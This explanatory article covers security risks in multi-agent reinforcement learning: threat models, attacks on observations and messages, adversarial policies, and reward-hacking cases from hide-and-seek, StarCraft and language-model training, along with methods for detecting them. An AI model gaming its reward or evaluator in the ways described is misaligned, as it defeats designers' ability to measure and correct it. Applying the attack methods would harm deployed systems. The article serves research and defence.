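# Security risks in multi-agent reinforcement learning and how to reduce them

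## How agents learn among other agents, and where an attacker can reach them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its best-known products are programs that reached professional level at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's landmarks. Researchers also study it for practical work, and *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) discusses teams of agents that would defend computer networks.

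Most of these systems use neural networks, which have a well-known weakness: a small change to the input can produce a large change in the output. Using several agents adds further weaknesses because each agent's success depends on what the others do. An opponent, a bad teammate or a false message can badly disrupt an agent that works well on its own. Agents can also do damage without an attacker if the reward they learn from doesn't match what their designers intended.

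### Learning from reward

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and pursues a goal that training or instructions have given it. Reinforcement learning proceeds in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, for example the position of every piece on a board. The agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the training process gives the agent a number, the reward, to indicate how well it did. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

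$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

This procedure doesn't account for the designer's purpose, so if a shortcut raises the reward, training strengthens the shortcut. This failure is known as reward hacking. The standard mathematics for a single agent also assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, so the same action in the same state always has the same chances of each outcome. A second learning agent breaks that assumption because its behavior changes as it learns.

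### Markov games

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model from game theory as the replacement. A Markov game consists of:

1. a set of states $S$;
2. a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$;
3. a transition function, which takes the current state and one action from every agent and gives the probability of each next state;
4. a reward function $R_i$ for each agent, which also depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

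Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards. In many applications, an agent observes only part of the state, such as its surroundings on a map, and its policy must choose actions based on that observation.

The rewards determine whether a game is cooperative, competitive or mixed. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In the usual zero-sum form of a competitive game, one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed games combine the two. In a match between two teams, for example, teammates share a reward while the teams compete for it.

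The transition function takes every agent's actions as input, so each agent's environment includes the other agents' policies and changes when they do. Mavroudis and colleagues call this the moving target problem. They also note that agents explore by sometimes acting at random, and that if each of $n$ agents does so with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that at least one is acting at random is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. With ten agents each exploring 5% of the time, at least one acts at random on about 40% of steps. Agents therefore see a lot of erratic behaviour from their teammates during training, and a teammate under hostile control may not stand out.

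### Self-play and centralised training

Two training methods come up constantly in this field, and each leaves a characteristic gap.

Self-play trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme in which the training program keeps a population of policies, trains a new policy against opponents drawn from it, adds the result to the population, and then adjusts how it draws the next opponents. The opponents improve along with the learner, and the method has produced superhuman players of Go and chess. But the learner only faces policies from its own training process. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, beating every earlier version is weak evidence of how the agent will do against an unfamiliar opponent.

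Cooperative teams more often use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use information from all the agents, but after deployment each agent acts only on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes this as the most common approach. A typical version gives each agent a policy network and adds a "critic", a network that estimates how much reward the team can expect from the current situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic can use all the available information because the agents don't use the critic after training.

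This weakens security because the critic, the only component with a view of the whole team, is no longer there when a deployed system is attacked. If one agent receives a false reading, nothing in the standard design compares it with what its teammates see. Designers also often give identical agents the same network weights to speed up training. An input that fools one such agent seems likely to fool the rest, though Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) could offer this only as a hypothesis in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), their survey of attacks on these systems.

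### How badly can a policy lose?

Win rates depend on who the opponents were. Exploitability is an attempt to get rid of that dependence: it is how much the best possible opponent gains against a fixed policy, beyond what it would gain against perfect play. For a two-player zero-sum game,

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - u^*$$

where $\pi$ is the fixed policy, $\sigma$ ranges over everything the opponent could do, $u$ is the opponent's expected payoff, and $u^*$ is its payoff when both sides play perfectly. "Perfectly" here means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can gain by changing only its own.

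Take rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent's three options are worth:

- paper: $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.25$
- rock: $0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 1 = 0$
- scissors: $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = -0.25$

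The best reply is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.25 points a round. Perfect play, which chooses each move one third of the time, holds any opponent to an average of 0, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25. Perfect play guarantees only that a player won't lose on average, and it still ties on average against someone who always plays rock.

Littman's paper includes an experiment of this kind, on a toy version of soccer for two players on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained two policies with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action and picks the best one, and two with minimax-Q, a variant that prepares for the worst-case opponent. One of the Q-learners trained against another Q-learner. It won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written policy, the best result of the four. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger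 to beat it. Neither Q-learner won any games against its challenger, while the minimax-Q policies, which had looked mediocre against the hand-written player, still won 35.0% and 37.5%. The reason is specific to this game, where every predictable attack has a perfect defence and Q-learning produces predictable policies. But testing against only the random and hand-written players would have ranked one of the two most fragile policies as the strongest.

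Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in large games, because the calculation has to visit every decision point, and two-player no-limit poker has around $10^{160}$ of them. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead trains an attacker against a victim whose policy is fixed and measures how much the attacker wins. Littman used the same method on a much smaller scale. It works because a fixed victim can be treated as part of the environment, so finding the best reply to it is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

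This gives only a lower bound, and the chess result from Timbers and colleagues shows how loose it can be. Their attacker learned to beat an early version of their chess program but failed completely against versions with more training, which were still weak by chess-engine standards. They think the attacker never happened to win a game, and so had no reward to learn from. A failed attack of this sort is poor evidence that a policy is safe.

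Exploitability also doesn't show how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program with one hidden losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest considering how much training the attacker needed as well.

### Threat models

Whether a result like Littman's is a concern depends on what a real attacker could do. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what it knows, and what it can change and when. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on machine learning in general by much the same criteria.

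An attacker may want to cause any failure or have a narrower goal. Standen and colleagues distinguish attacks that only disrupt the victim from attacks that force a particular action, lead the victim to a particular state, or lower its reward.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim. With white-box access, the attacker knows the victim's network completely. With grey-box access, it can query the network but not see inside, and with black-box access it can only observe the victim's behavior. (Many papers also count query access as black-box.) *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) compared eight earlier attacks and found that five needed the policy itself, while all eight needed both the agents' observations and their actions. An outsider would have difficulty getting that much access,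 but the paper also presents an attack that needs only the observations, and data from as few as 1,000 steps could be enough to prepare it. In several of the 22 test tasks, it did as well as or better than attacks that first learn to imitate the victim.

Capability covers what the attacker can access and what limits it faces. In attacks on observations, the usual limit is a budget $\epsilon$, the most the attacker may change any single number that an agent receives. Other limits cap the number of agents it can corrupt or restrict it to legal moves.

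An attacker present during training can teach the victim the wrong policy, while one that arrives after deployment can only exploit the policy the victim has already learned. Agents that keep learning after deployment are exposed to both kinds of attack, because anyone who influences what they experience also influences what they learn. Mavroudis and colleagues warn that online learning makes the security problem much worse.

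### The routes in

The survey by Standen and colleagues narrowed some 350 papers to 57 and sorted the attacks by how they reach the victim. An attacker can alter the victim's actions, its observations, or the messages between agents, or it can send new messages of its own. It can also create situations the victim handles badly just by acting in the environment. A policy trained to do this to one specific victim is called an adversarial policy.

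Standen and colleagues rate this last route as the most feasible of the five but the least effective. The low effectiveness rating is hard to reconcile with Littman's challengers, which used only legal moves and never lost a game to a Q-learner. Timbers and colleagues also trained an attacker that reliably beat a strong Go program using legal moves. However, the attacker had access to the victim's policy, and its wins depended on how computer Go scores dead stones.

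The survey leaves out attacks during training. With those added, and with the agents' surrounding software, there are seven main points of entry:

- Agents can find ways to raise the reward without doing the job, and an attacker who can edit the reward during training can teach them the wrong job.
- An opponent can steer play into situations that the victim never learned to handle.
- A teammate can turn hostile or break down while the rest of the team goes on relying on it.
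- An attacker can falsify sensor readings, as in the experiments on a simulated robot hand in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).
- Agents that coordinate through messages can be led astray by altered ones, the weakness that Standen, Kim and Szabo, in *Finding the Weakest Link*, set out to exploit.
- Someone who tampers with the training data can steer an agent towards a policy of the attacker's choosing.
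- Agents may share memory, tools and permissions, which *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) treats as a source of risks that a lone agent doesn't have.

The routes on this list through opponents, teammates, messages and shared resources exist only because there are other agents. A lone agent can also be attacked through its reward, sensors and training data, but when there are other agents, these attacks can spread from one to another. An attacker who can't tamper with one agent's sensors can instead fool a neighbouring agent, whose actions then pass the error on. Standen and colleagues expected such cascades, and in 2023 they still listed measuring them as an open problem.

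An attacker can also target cooperation itself. In the StarCraft tasks that Andam and colleagues used, a team does well when all its agents fire on the weakest enemy. Small errors in what the agents observe can disrupt this if they make the agents disagree and fire at different enemies. Because the other agents keep learning, a team that passed its tests last month may also have different policies today.

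### Harm without an attacker

All of this assumes an attacker who wants the system to fail. Agents can cause the same kinds of harm just by pursuing their own reward, but the security literature mostly leaves this out. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

A self-interested agent can be hard to distinguish from an attacker. In their survey, Standen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Blumenkamp and a co-author trained a cooperating team, froze its policies, and then trained one more agent that could send the team messages. The new agent's main objective was to maximise its own reward, and the damage to the team was a side effect. Standen and colleagues still class this as an attack, which is reasonable because the team could not have told whether the harm was deliberate.

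The difference matters more to whoever has to fix the problem. Guarding the sensors, authenticating the messages and keeping the policy secret help against an outsider, but they do little about an agent that belongs to the system, sends genuine messages and does exactly what its reward encourages. To deal with such an agent, the designers have to change the reward or restrict what the agent can do to pursue it.

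## Hide-and-seek agents that exploited their simulator

In 2019, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that competition was enough to teach the agents to use tools. Nobody attacked the system, but both teams also learned to win by exploiting quirks of the simulated physics that the designers hadn't known about.

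### The game and its six strategies

Each team had one to three agents. The arena held three to nine boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms in random positions. The MuJoCo physics simulator calculated how everything moved. An agent could move, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it.

A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty of 10 for an agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. No part of the reward depended on boxes or ramps.

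The agents trained by self-play and went through up to six strategies:

| Games played so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both | Seekers chase, hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the shelter and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
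| 380 million | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the shelter ("box surfing") |
| 458 million | Hiders | Lock every box before building the shelter |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues. All are approximate. A separate measurement in the Baker paper puts ramp locking at 132 million games.

### Which strategies were exploits

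The researchers had hoped for tool use such as building shelters and using ramps, but box surfing surprised them. Once the hiders had locked the ramps at the edge, the seekers could no longer bring a ramp to the shelter. They could still bring a box to a ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. MuJoCo moved an agent by applying a force to it, even when the agent wasn't touching the ground, and grabbing a box attached it to the agent. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab it and move forward, taking the box along. It could then get over the shelter wall from the box, which changed its reward from −1 to +1 at every remaining step.

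The designers left this quirk in place and counted box surfing as the fifth strategy. The only countermeasure, a partial one, came from the hiders, who learned to lock the boxes. Their reward kept falling even then, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

The designers added outer walls and the penalty for leaving the play area in response to an earlier exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes a first version of the arena that had no boundary. The hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This earned the hiders +1 at every step, and the seekers could not counter it. OpenAI's own list of surprising behaviours, which Packt Hub reproduced, describes the trick as rare. Both accounts can be right if hiders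 seldom discovered it but always won once they had.

Hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, the simulator let it pass through the wall. With the ramps gone, the seekers couldn't climb into a shelter. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for taking objects outside, which would have discouraged this trick. Seekers also exploited ramps, launching themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

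Only the designers distinguished inventive strategies from exploits. Locking a ramp at the far edge and pushing it through the wall both kept the seekers from using it and earned the hiders the same reward, so training gave the hiders no incentive to prefer one over the other.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this gap precise. Call the reward used in training the proxy, and the reward that would capture what the designers want the true reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

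$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress to the training process but makes the result worse.

Here is an example with invented scores for the hiders. A game has 144 scored steps. Suppose a team that builds a shelter stays hidden for 120 of them and is in view for 24, while a team that runs away with a wall stays hidden for all 144. Suppose also that the designers want hiding inside the arena, so the true reward is +1 for each step spent hidden inside it and −1 for any other step. Ignoring discounting:

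| Hiders' policy | Original proxy | True reward | Proxy with −10 per step outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Run away | 144 | −144 | −1,296 |

Running away scores highest under the original proxy and lowest under the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The penalty is large enough to restore the right order, but if the hiders lost the 10 points only once per game, running away would still score highest, 134 to 96.

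Skalse and colleagues proved that it is almost impossible to design a proxy that never conflicts with the true reward if the agent may use any policy, including ones that act partly at random. The only exceptions are proxies that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and the useless case in which one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, useful proxies that never conflict with the true reward always exist.

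This result shows what could go wrong, but training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It also assumes one agent in a fixed environment, so applying it to hide-and-seek requires holding the seekers' policy fixed while comparing hiders. Once the seekers learn something new, the scores in the table change, and a previously worthless loophole may become the hiders' best option.

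### Why competition keeps the search going

An agent alone in a fixed environment can settle on the first policy that works well. In hide-and-seek, one team's success lowered the other team's reward, so a team that stuck with one policy soon started losing. For example, the seekers had little to gain from riding boxes, or "box surfing", while they could drag ramps to the shelter. Once the hiders locked the ramps, the seekers needed another way in.

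The researchers had expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps, but box surfing appeared about 270 million games later. A team that stopped testing its simulator once the ramps were locked would have concluded that the boxes could not be exploited.

This is good evidence that competition can expose loopholes, but Baker and colleagues didn't run a controlled comparison of how many loopholes agents find with and without opponents. Lone agents find them too. In a case that Dharna and colleagues retell, an agent playing a boat-racing game scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race, by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets.

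Rewards that depend on several learners also create loopholes that a lone agent can't use. In a training method called PAIRED, one agent designs tasks for two others, and its reward is the gap between their scores. This is meant to make it look for tasks that one of them can solve and the other can't yet. When the method's developers tried it on simulated robots, the designing agent applied forces to the other two and seemed to tell them apart. It pushed hard on the one that was supposed to fail and gently on the other, which widened the gap without producing a useful task. The developers didn't establish how it recognised them.

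### Patches, penalties and random variation

The penalty for leaving the arena worked because a program can check an agent's position exactly. Experiments with language models suggest that being able to detect violations matters a great deal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for detected hacking let performance on the real task recover. Raising the penalty also cut one model's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on a set of programming problems outside its training data. However, training required some information about the true reward or about whether an answer was a hack.

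A penalty based on a detector's guess also penalizes some honest work. *hacktrace* (2026) compared two detectors of cheating in code, and between 9% and 17% of honest solutions that passed their tests scored above 0.5 on the detector's scale from 0 to 1. Some passing solutions still cheated, 2.2% with the better detector and 5.6% with the other. Designers can also forbid cheating in a language model's instructions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tries this on coding agents.

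Agents may also get around a penalty. Baker and colleagues tried a variant in which seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. During the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes, rather than building a large fort around the food as the researchers had expected. The researchers then varied a penalty for hiders that came close to the outer walls. The trick took 35 billion steps of experience to appear without the penalty, 70 billion when the penalty applied after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. In the last case, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. The penalty delayed the strategy but didn't prevent it, though this is a weak test of penalties in general because this one wasn't designed to stop the trick.

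The more basic problem is that someone has to find an exploit before they can penalise it. Dharna and colleagues describe two successive exploits in a StarCraft II benchmark. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. Instead of finishing these units off, the agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. In other experiments, without the detailed damage reward, the agents ran out of the area where they had control, and the game's competent built-in AI took over and fought for them. The designers then had to change the boundary rules as well.

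*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates this cycle for language models by proposing new penalties during training. The method allowed longer training and produced better answers, while retraining the reward model on the discovered hacks didn't prevent hacking. But it can't prevent a hack from happening the first time.

Another common remedy is to randomise the environment so that agents can't rely on one layout. Baker and colleagues randomised team sizes, boxes, walls and starting positions in hide-and-seek, and still saw all six strategies, including box surfing. In three set-ups with no walls and one agent per team, only two stages appeared, and in two of those set-ups the hiders ran away behind a box. Random variation can break a trick that depends on a particular layout, but not one that uses a simulator rule that holds in every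 layout, such as the rule that lets an agent push itself while off the ground.

### Combining several rewards

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that adding a second reward to cover what the first leaves out can fail, even when both rewards are reasonable. The study looked at single language models, but a designer who adds up rewards for a team could have the same problem.

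In one experiment, researchers trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 63.4% of new problems within four attempts when it trained on correctness alone. With the two rewards averaged, it learned to give only a guess, so its average answer shrank from 310 tokens to 9 and it solved 22.0% of the problems.

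Their explanation is that brevity is available on every problem and correctness isn't. In their simplified model, a policy chooses between an easy action and a hard one. The easy action always earns the secondary reward and earns the primary one with probability $\eta$. The hard action satisfies both with the same probability $\eta$, and otherwise earns only the primary reward with probability $\rho$. If the combined reward $f$ treats the two parts alike, the easy action's average lead is

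$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr)$$

where $f(1,0)$ is the combined reward for satisfying one part and $f(0,0)$ for satisfying neither. The lead is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. Even if the hard action is quite reliable, with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the easy one leads by 9% of the credit for a single success. Li and colleagues proved that an averaged version of the training process then ends up at the easy action from any starting point.

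Giving the secondary reward less weight may not fix the problem, because the training method can cancel the weight. The method generates a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four are short. If brevity has weight $w$, the short answers get a reward of $w$ and the long ones get 0. The average and standard deviation are both $w/2$, so each short answer gets a score of $(w - w/2)/(w/2) = 1$, however small $w$ is.

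Li and colleagues tested this with a plainly flawed secondary reward, which rewarded any negative final answer even though only about 5% of the problems had one. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all answers ended up negative at every weight they tried from 0.1 to 0.5. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 did not cause this problem. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another.

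Their defence, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays the secondary reward only when the primary one has been earned:

$$f = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $R_P$ is the primary reward, $R_A$ is the secondary one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct short answer scores 1, a correct long answer scores 0.5, and a wrong answer scores 0. Trained with this reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of the problems with answers averaging 175 tokens. Compared with training on correctness alone, its accuracy was about five percentage points lower and its answers were 44% shorter.

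To choose the primary reward automatically, the method briefly trains a copy of the model on each reward and picks the one that changes the model least. This assumes that an exploitable reward pulls a model towards odd behaviour. The method picked correctness in every test, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove a reward is sound. If the correctness check has a loophole, the gate will protect it.

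In 2019, Baker and colleagues built a similar gate into another variant of hide-and-seek, where hiders earned extra reward for eating food, but only while all of them were hidden. The hiders learned to build their shelter around the food. When the food kept reappearing in different places across a larger area, they ignored it and built a small shelter for themselves. Despite the gate, they gave up eating, but this was the less important of the two goals.

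### Stress tests of the evaluator

Designers can also search for flaws in the reward before agents exploit them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) freeze a reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers, and train a "Hacker" policy to find its weaknesses. A second network, the "Auditor", learns to recognise the exploits from activity inside the reward model. This is an exploitability test of the reward model, and as with other such tests, failing to find a weakness doesn't show that none exists. Encouragingly, an Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. Hacking also transferred, and a Hacker trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without being rewarded for it.

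Automatic detection of reward hacking during training is not fully reliable. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested six detectors on games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. On expert-labelled episodes, about 20% of the alarms were false, and the detectors missed about 18% of the hacking. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which designers often can't measure.

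In the multi-agent cases, problems were hard to spot from the reward alone. Baker and colleagues note that a team's reward is not enough to tell whether both sides are improving or neither is, so they also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved. Box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement. In the StarCraft case, rewards were rising and the researchers thought training was on course until they watched the agents.

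## Simulated robots beaten by opponents that fall over

The hide-and-seek teams had to keep up with rivals that were still learning. A deployed system has usually stopped learning, so an attacker can practise against it until a strategy works. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers this way against simulated humanoid robots that played well against normal opponents. Some of the attackers won most of their matches while lying on the ground.

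Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning added noise directly to the victim's observations, which few real attackers could do. Another driver can't edit the pixels in a self-driving car's camera feed, but can change what the camera records by choosing where to drive. Gleave and colleagues therefore let the attacker control only an opponent's body. The attacker had black-box access to the victim and could play against it as often as it liked.

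They also assumed that the victim's policy was frozen. This is realistic, since engineers often freeze a safety-critical system after validating it so that further training can't introduce new faults. But freezing the system also gives the attacker a fixed target.

### A frozen victim is part of the environment

In a two-player Markov game, the next state depends on both players' actions. Let $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v)$ be the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the attacker takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_v$. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is fixed, the victim chooses each action in state $s$ with a fixed probability $\pi_v(a_v \mid s)$. Averaging over the victim's choices gives

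$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_v)$$

Nothing on the right-hand side changes while the attacker learns, and the same averaging works for the attacker's reward. The attacker therefore faces a problem with one learner and fixed rules, as standard single-agent methods assume.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that when the attacker dives to the floor, the victim swerves left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. The victim falls with probability 0.5 if it swerves left and 0.1 if it swerves right. From the attacker's point of view, diving makes the victim fall with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.38$. If the victim were still learning, it would start to swerve right more often, and this probability would drop.

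The attacker doesn't need to know any of these probabilities, because it can learn what works by playing. Some victims had networks that remember earlier steps. The argument still holds for them if the state includes that memory, which the attacker can't see.

### Winning without standing up

The victims were policies that other researchers had trained and released for games in the MuJoCo simulator. They had learned by self-play against random older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues trained the attackers with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular single-agent method that improves a policy in small updates. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as its victim, in about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker's only reward came at the end of a match and was positive for a win and negative for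 a loss or a tie.

In the game "You Shall Not Pass", a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The victim, the runner, lost 47% of games to its normal opponent, a blocker from the same set of policies. It lost 86% to the attacker, which never stood up. The attacker fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. In "Kick and Defend", a penalty shootout, the attacker played goalkeeper and also never stood up.

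This also shows that self-play had not brought the runner and its normal opponent to a Nash equilibrium, since a different blocker did better against the same runner. An even better blocker may exist, so the runner could be more exploitable than this result shows.

### Was the runner confused or blocked?

A body on the floor might just be a good obstacle. To test this, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the victim by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a constant, a typical starting position. The rest of the victim's policy stayed the same. The blockers then won the following shares of games:

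| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% |

Masking made the runner worse against a normal blocker, but it beat the attacker in 99% of games. The attacker was still physically present and playing the same policy, so its earlier wins came from changing what the runner saw, not from skill at blocking. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, so the runner must have been using the information badly.

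This produces a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker beats the normal runner, the masked runner beats the attacker, and the normal runner does better than the masked one against ordinary opponents. This is surprising because in human sports, professionals reliably beat amateurs.

In "You Shall Not Pass" and sumo wrestling, the attacker must have found particular positions that disrupted the victim, because unfamiliar behaviour alone rarely won. Gleave and colleagues tested two opponents that nobody had optimised, one that moved at random and one that exerted no control over its body, and both won less than 1% of games. The evidence is weaker for "Kick and Defend", where the same two opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games. Some of the attacker's wins there could be due to the victim never having met such strange behaviour, or to a kicker that often misses.

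The researchers also built a statistical model of the activity in the victim's network during normal play and measured how unlikely the activity was against other opponents. The attacker caused the most unusual activity. The random opponent came close but almost never won outside the penalty shootout, so unusual activity alone doesn't explain the failures. It would also be an unreliable way to detect attacks, because in humanoid sumo, ordinary opponents from other training runs caused activity about as unusual as the random opponent did.

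### Weaker results in sumo

A sumo wrestler that falls loses, so an attacker can't win by lying down. In the humanoid version, the attacker learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. One victim tried to tackle it and fell over in 88% of matches. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than ordinary opponents did.

In the original version of the game, a match was a tie if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, to allow for attacks that work without contact.

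The attack did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this, because an ant's joint positions take 15 numbers to describe and a humanoid's take 24, so the attacker has fewer inputs to manipulate. The result fits their hypothesis, but a four-legged body is probably also harder to topple, which could explain the result too.

### Retraining the victim against its attacker

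The obvious defence is to train the victim against the attacker. Gleave and colleagues tried this in the game "You Shall Not Pass". They trained the victim, the runner, further against either the attacker alone or an opponent chosen at random each game from the attacker and the normal blocker. Both methods cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%.

The first runner, however, lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The second did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers suggest this may be because the original runner relied on cues that are useful against normal opponents but easy to manipulate. Learning to ignore those cues would make it worse in normal play.

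Gleave and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack, training new attackers from scratch against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the original attacker had, and they also beat the original runner. They did so by lying flat on the ground and physically tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this hopeful because the retrained runners seemed to resist being confused. That's a fair reading, but one round of retraining on one game is weak evidence, and the runners still lost just as often. Other researchers later repeated the cycle at much greater scale on the Go program KataGo.

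Training against a stronger attacker may also make a victim more resistant to attack. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) used the same games and gave the attacker a second network that learned to imitate the victim, so that the attacker could anticipate the victim's moves in situations it had rarely met. This made the attackers more successful. Victims retrained against them became substantially more resistant to adversarial policies, including those produced by other algorithms.

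### Attackers with a limited view

Gleave and colleagues' attacker faced a single victim and could see all of its joints. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attack would still work against a whole team that the attackers could only partly see. In their main game, the victims are a team of slow predators trying to catch faster prey, which the attacker controls.

Each attacking agent sees a varying number of predators, and the best response may depend on how many are in view. With three predators, an attacker may see none, one, two or all three. SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each of these four cases and switches between the policies during play. Some cases are rare, though. In one set-up, the attackers saw all three predators 65% of the time and none only 4% of the time. The method therefore copies some experience from each case to similar ones. Without this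 sharing, training separate policies worked worse than training a single one.

Ma and colleagues hid information in three ways: at random, beyond a certain distance, and, in a second game, inside a forest. The victims' performance, which combines how often they caught the prey and how often they collided with it, fell to 52%, 56% and 59% of the baseline respectively. That baseline is easy to beat because its prey moved in a straight line until they hit something. Prey trained by ordinary self-play are a better comparison. With a quarter of observations hidden, two of these prey facing three predators were caught in 92% of episodes. The catch rate fell to 78% when the prey used a single policy trained against the frozen victims, as in Gleave and colleagues' attack, and to 58% when they used SUB-PLAY.

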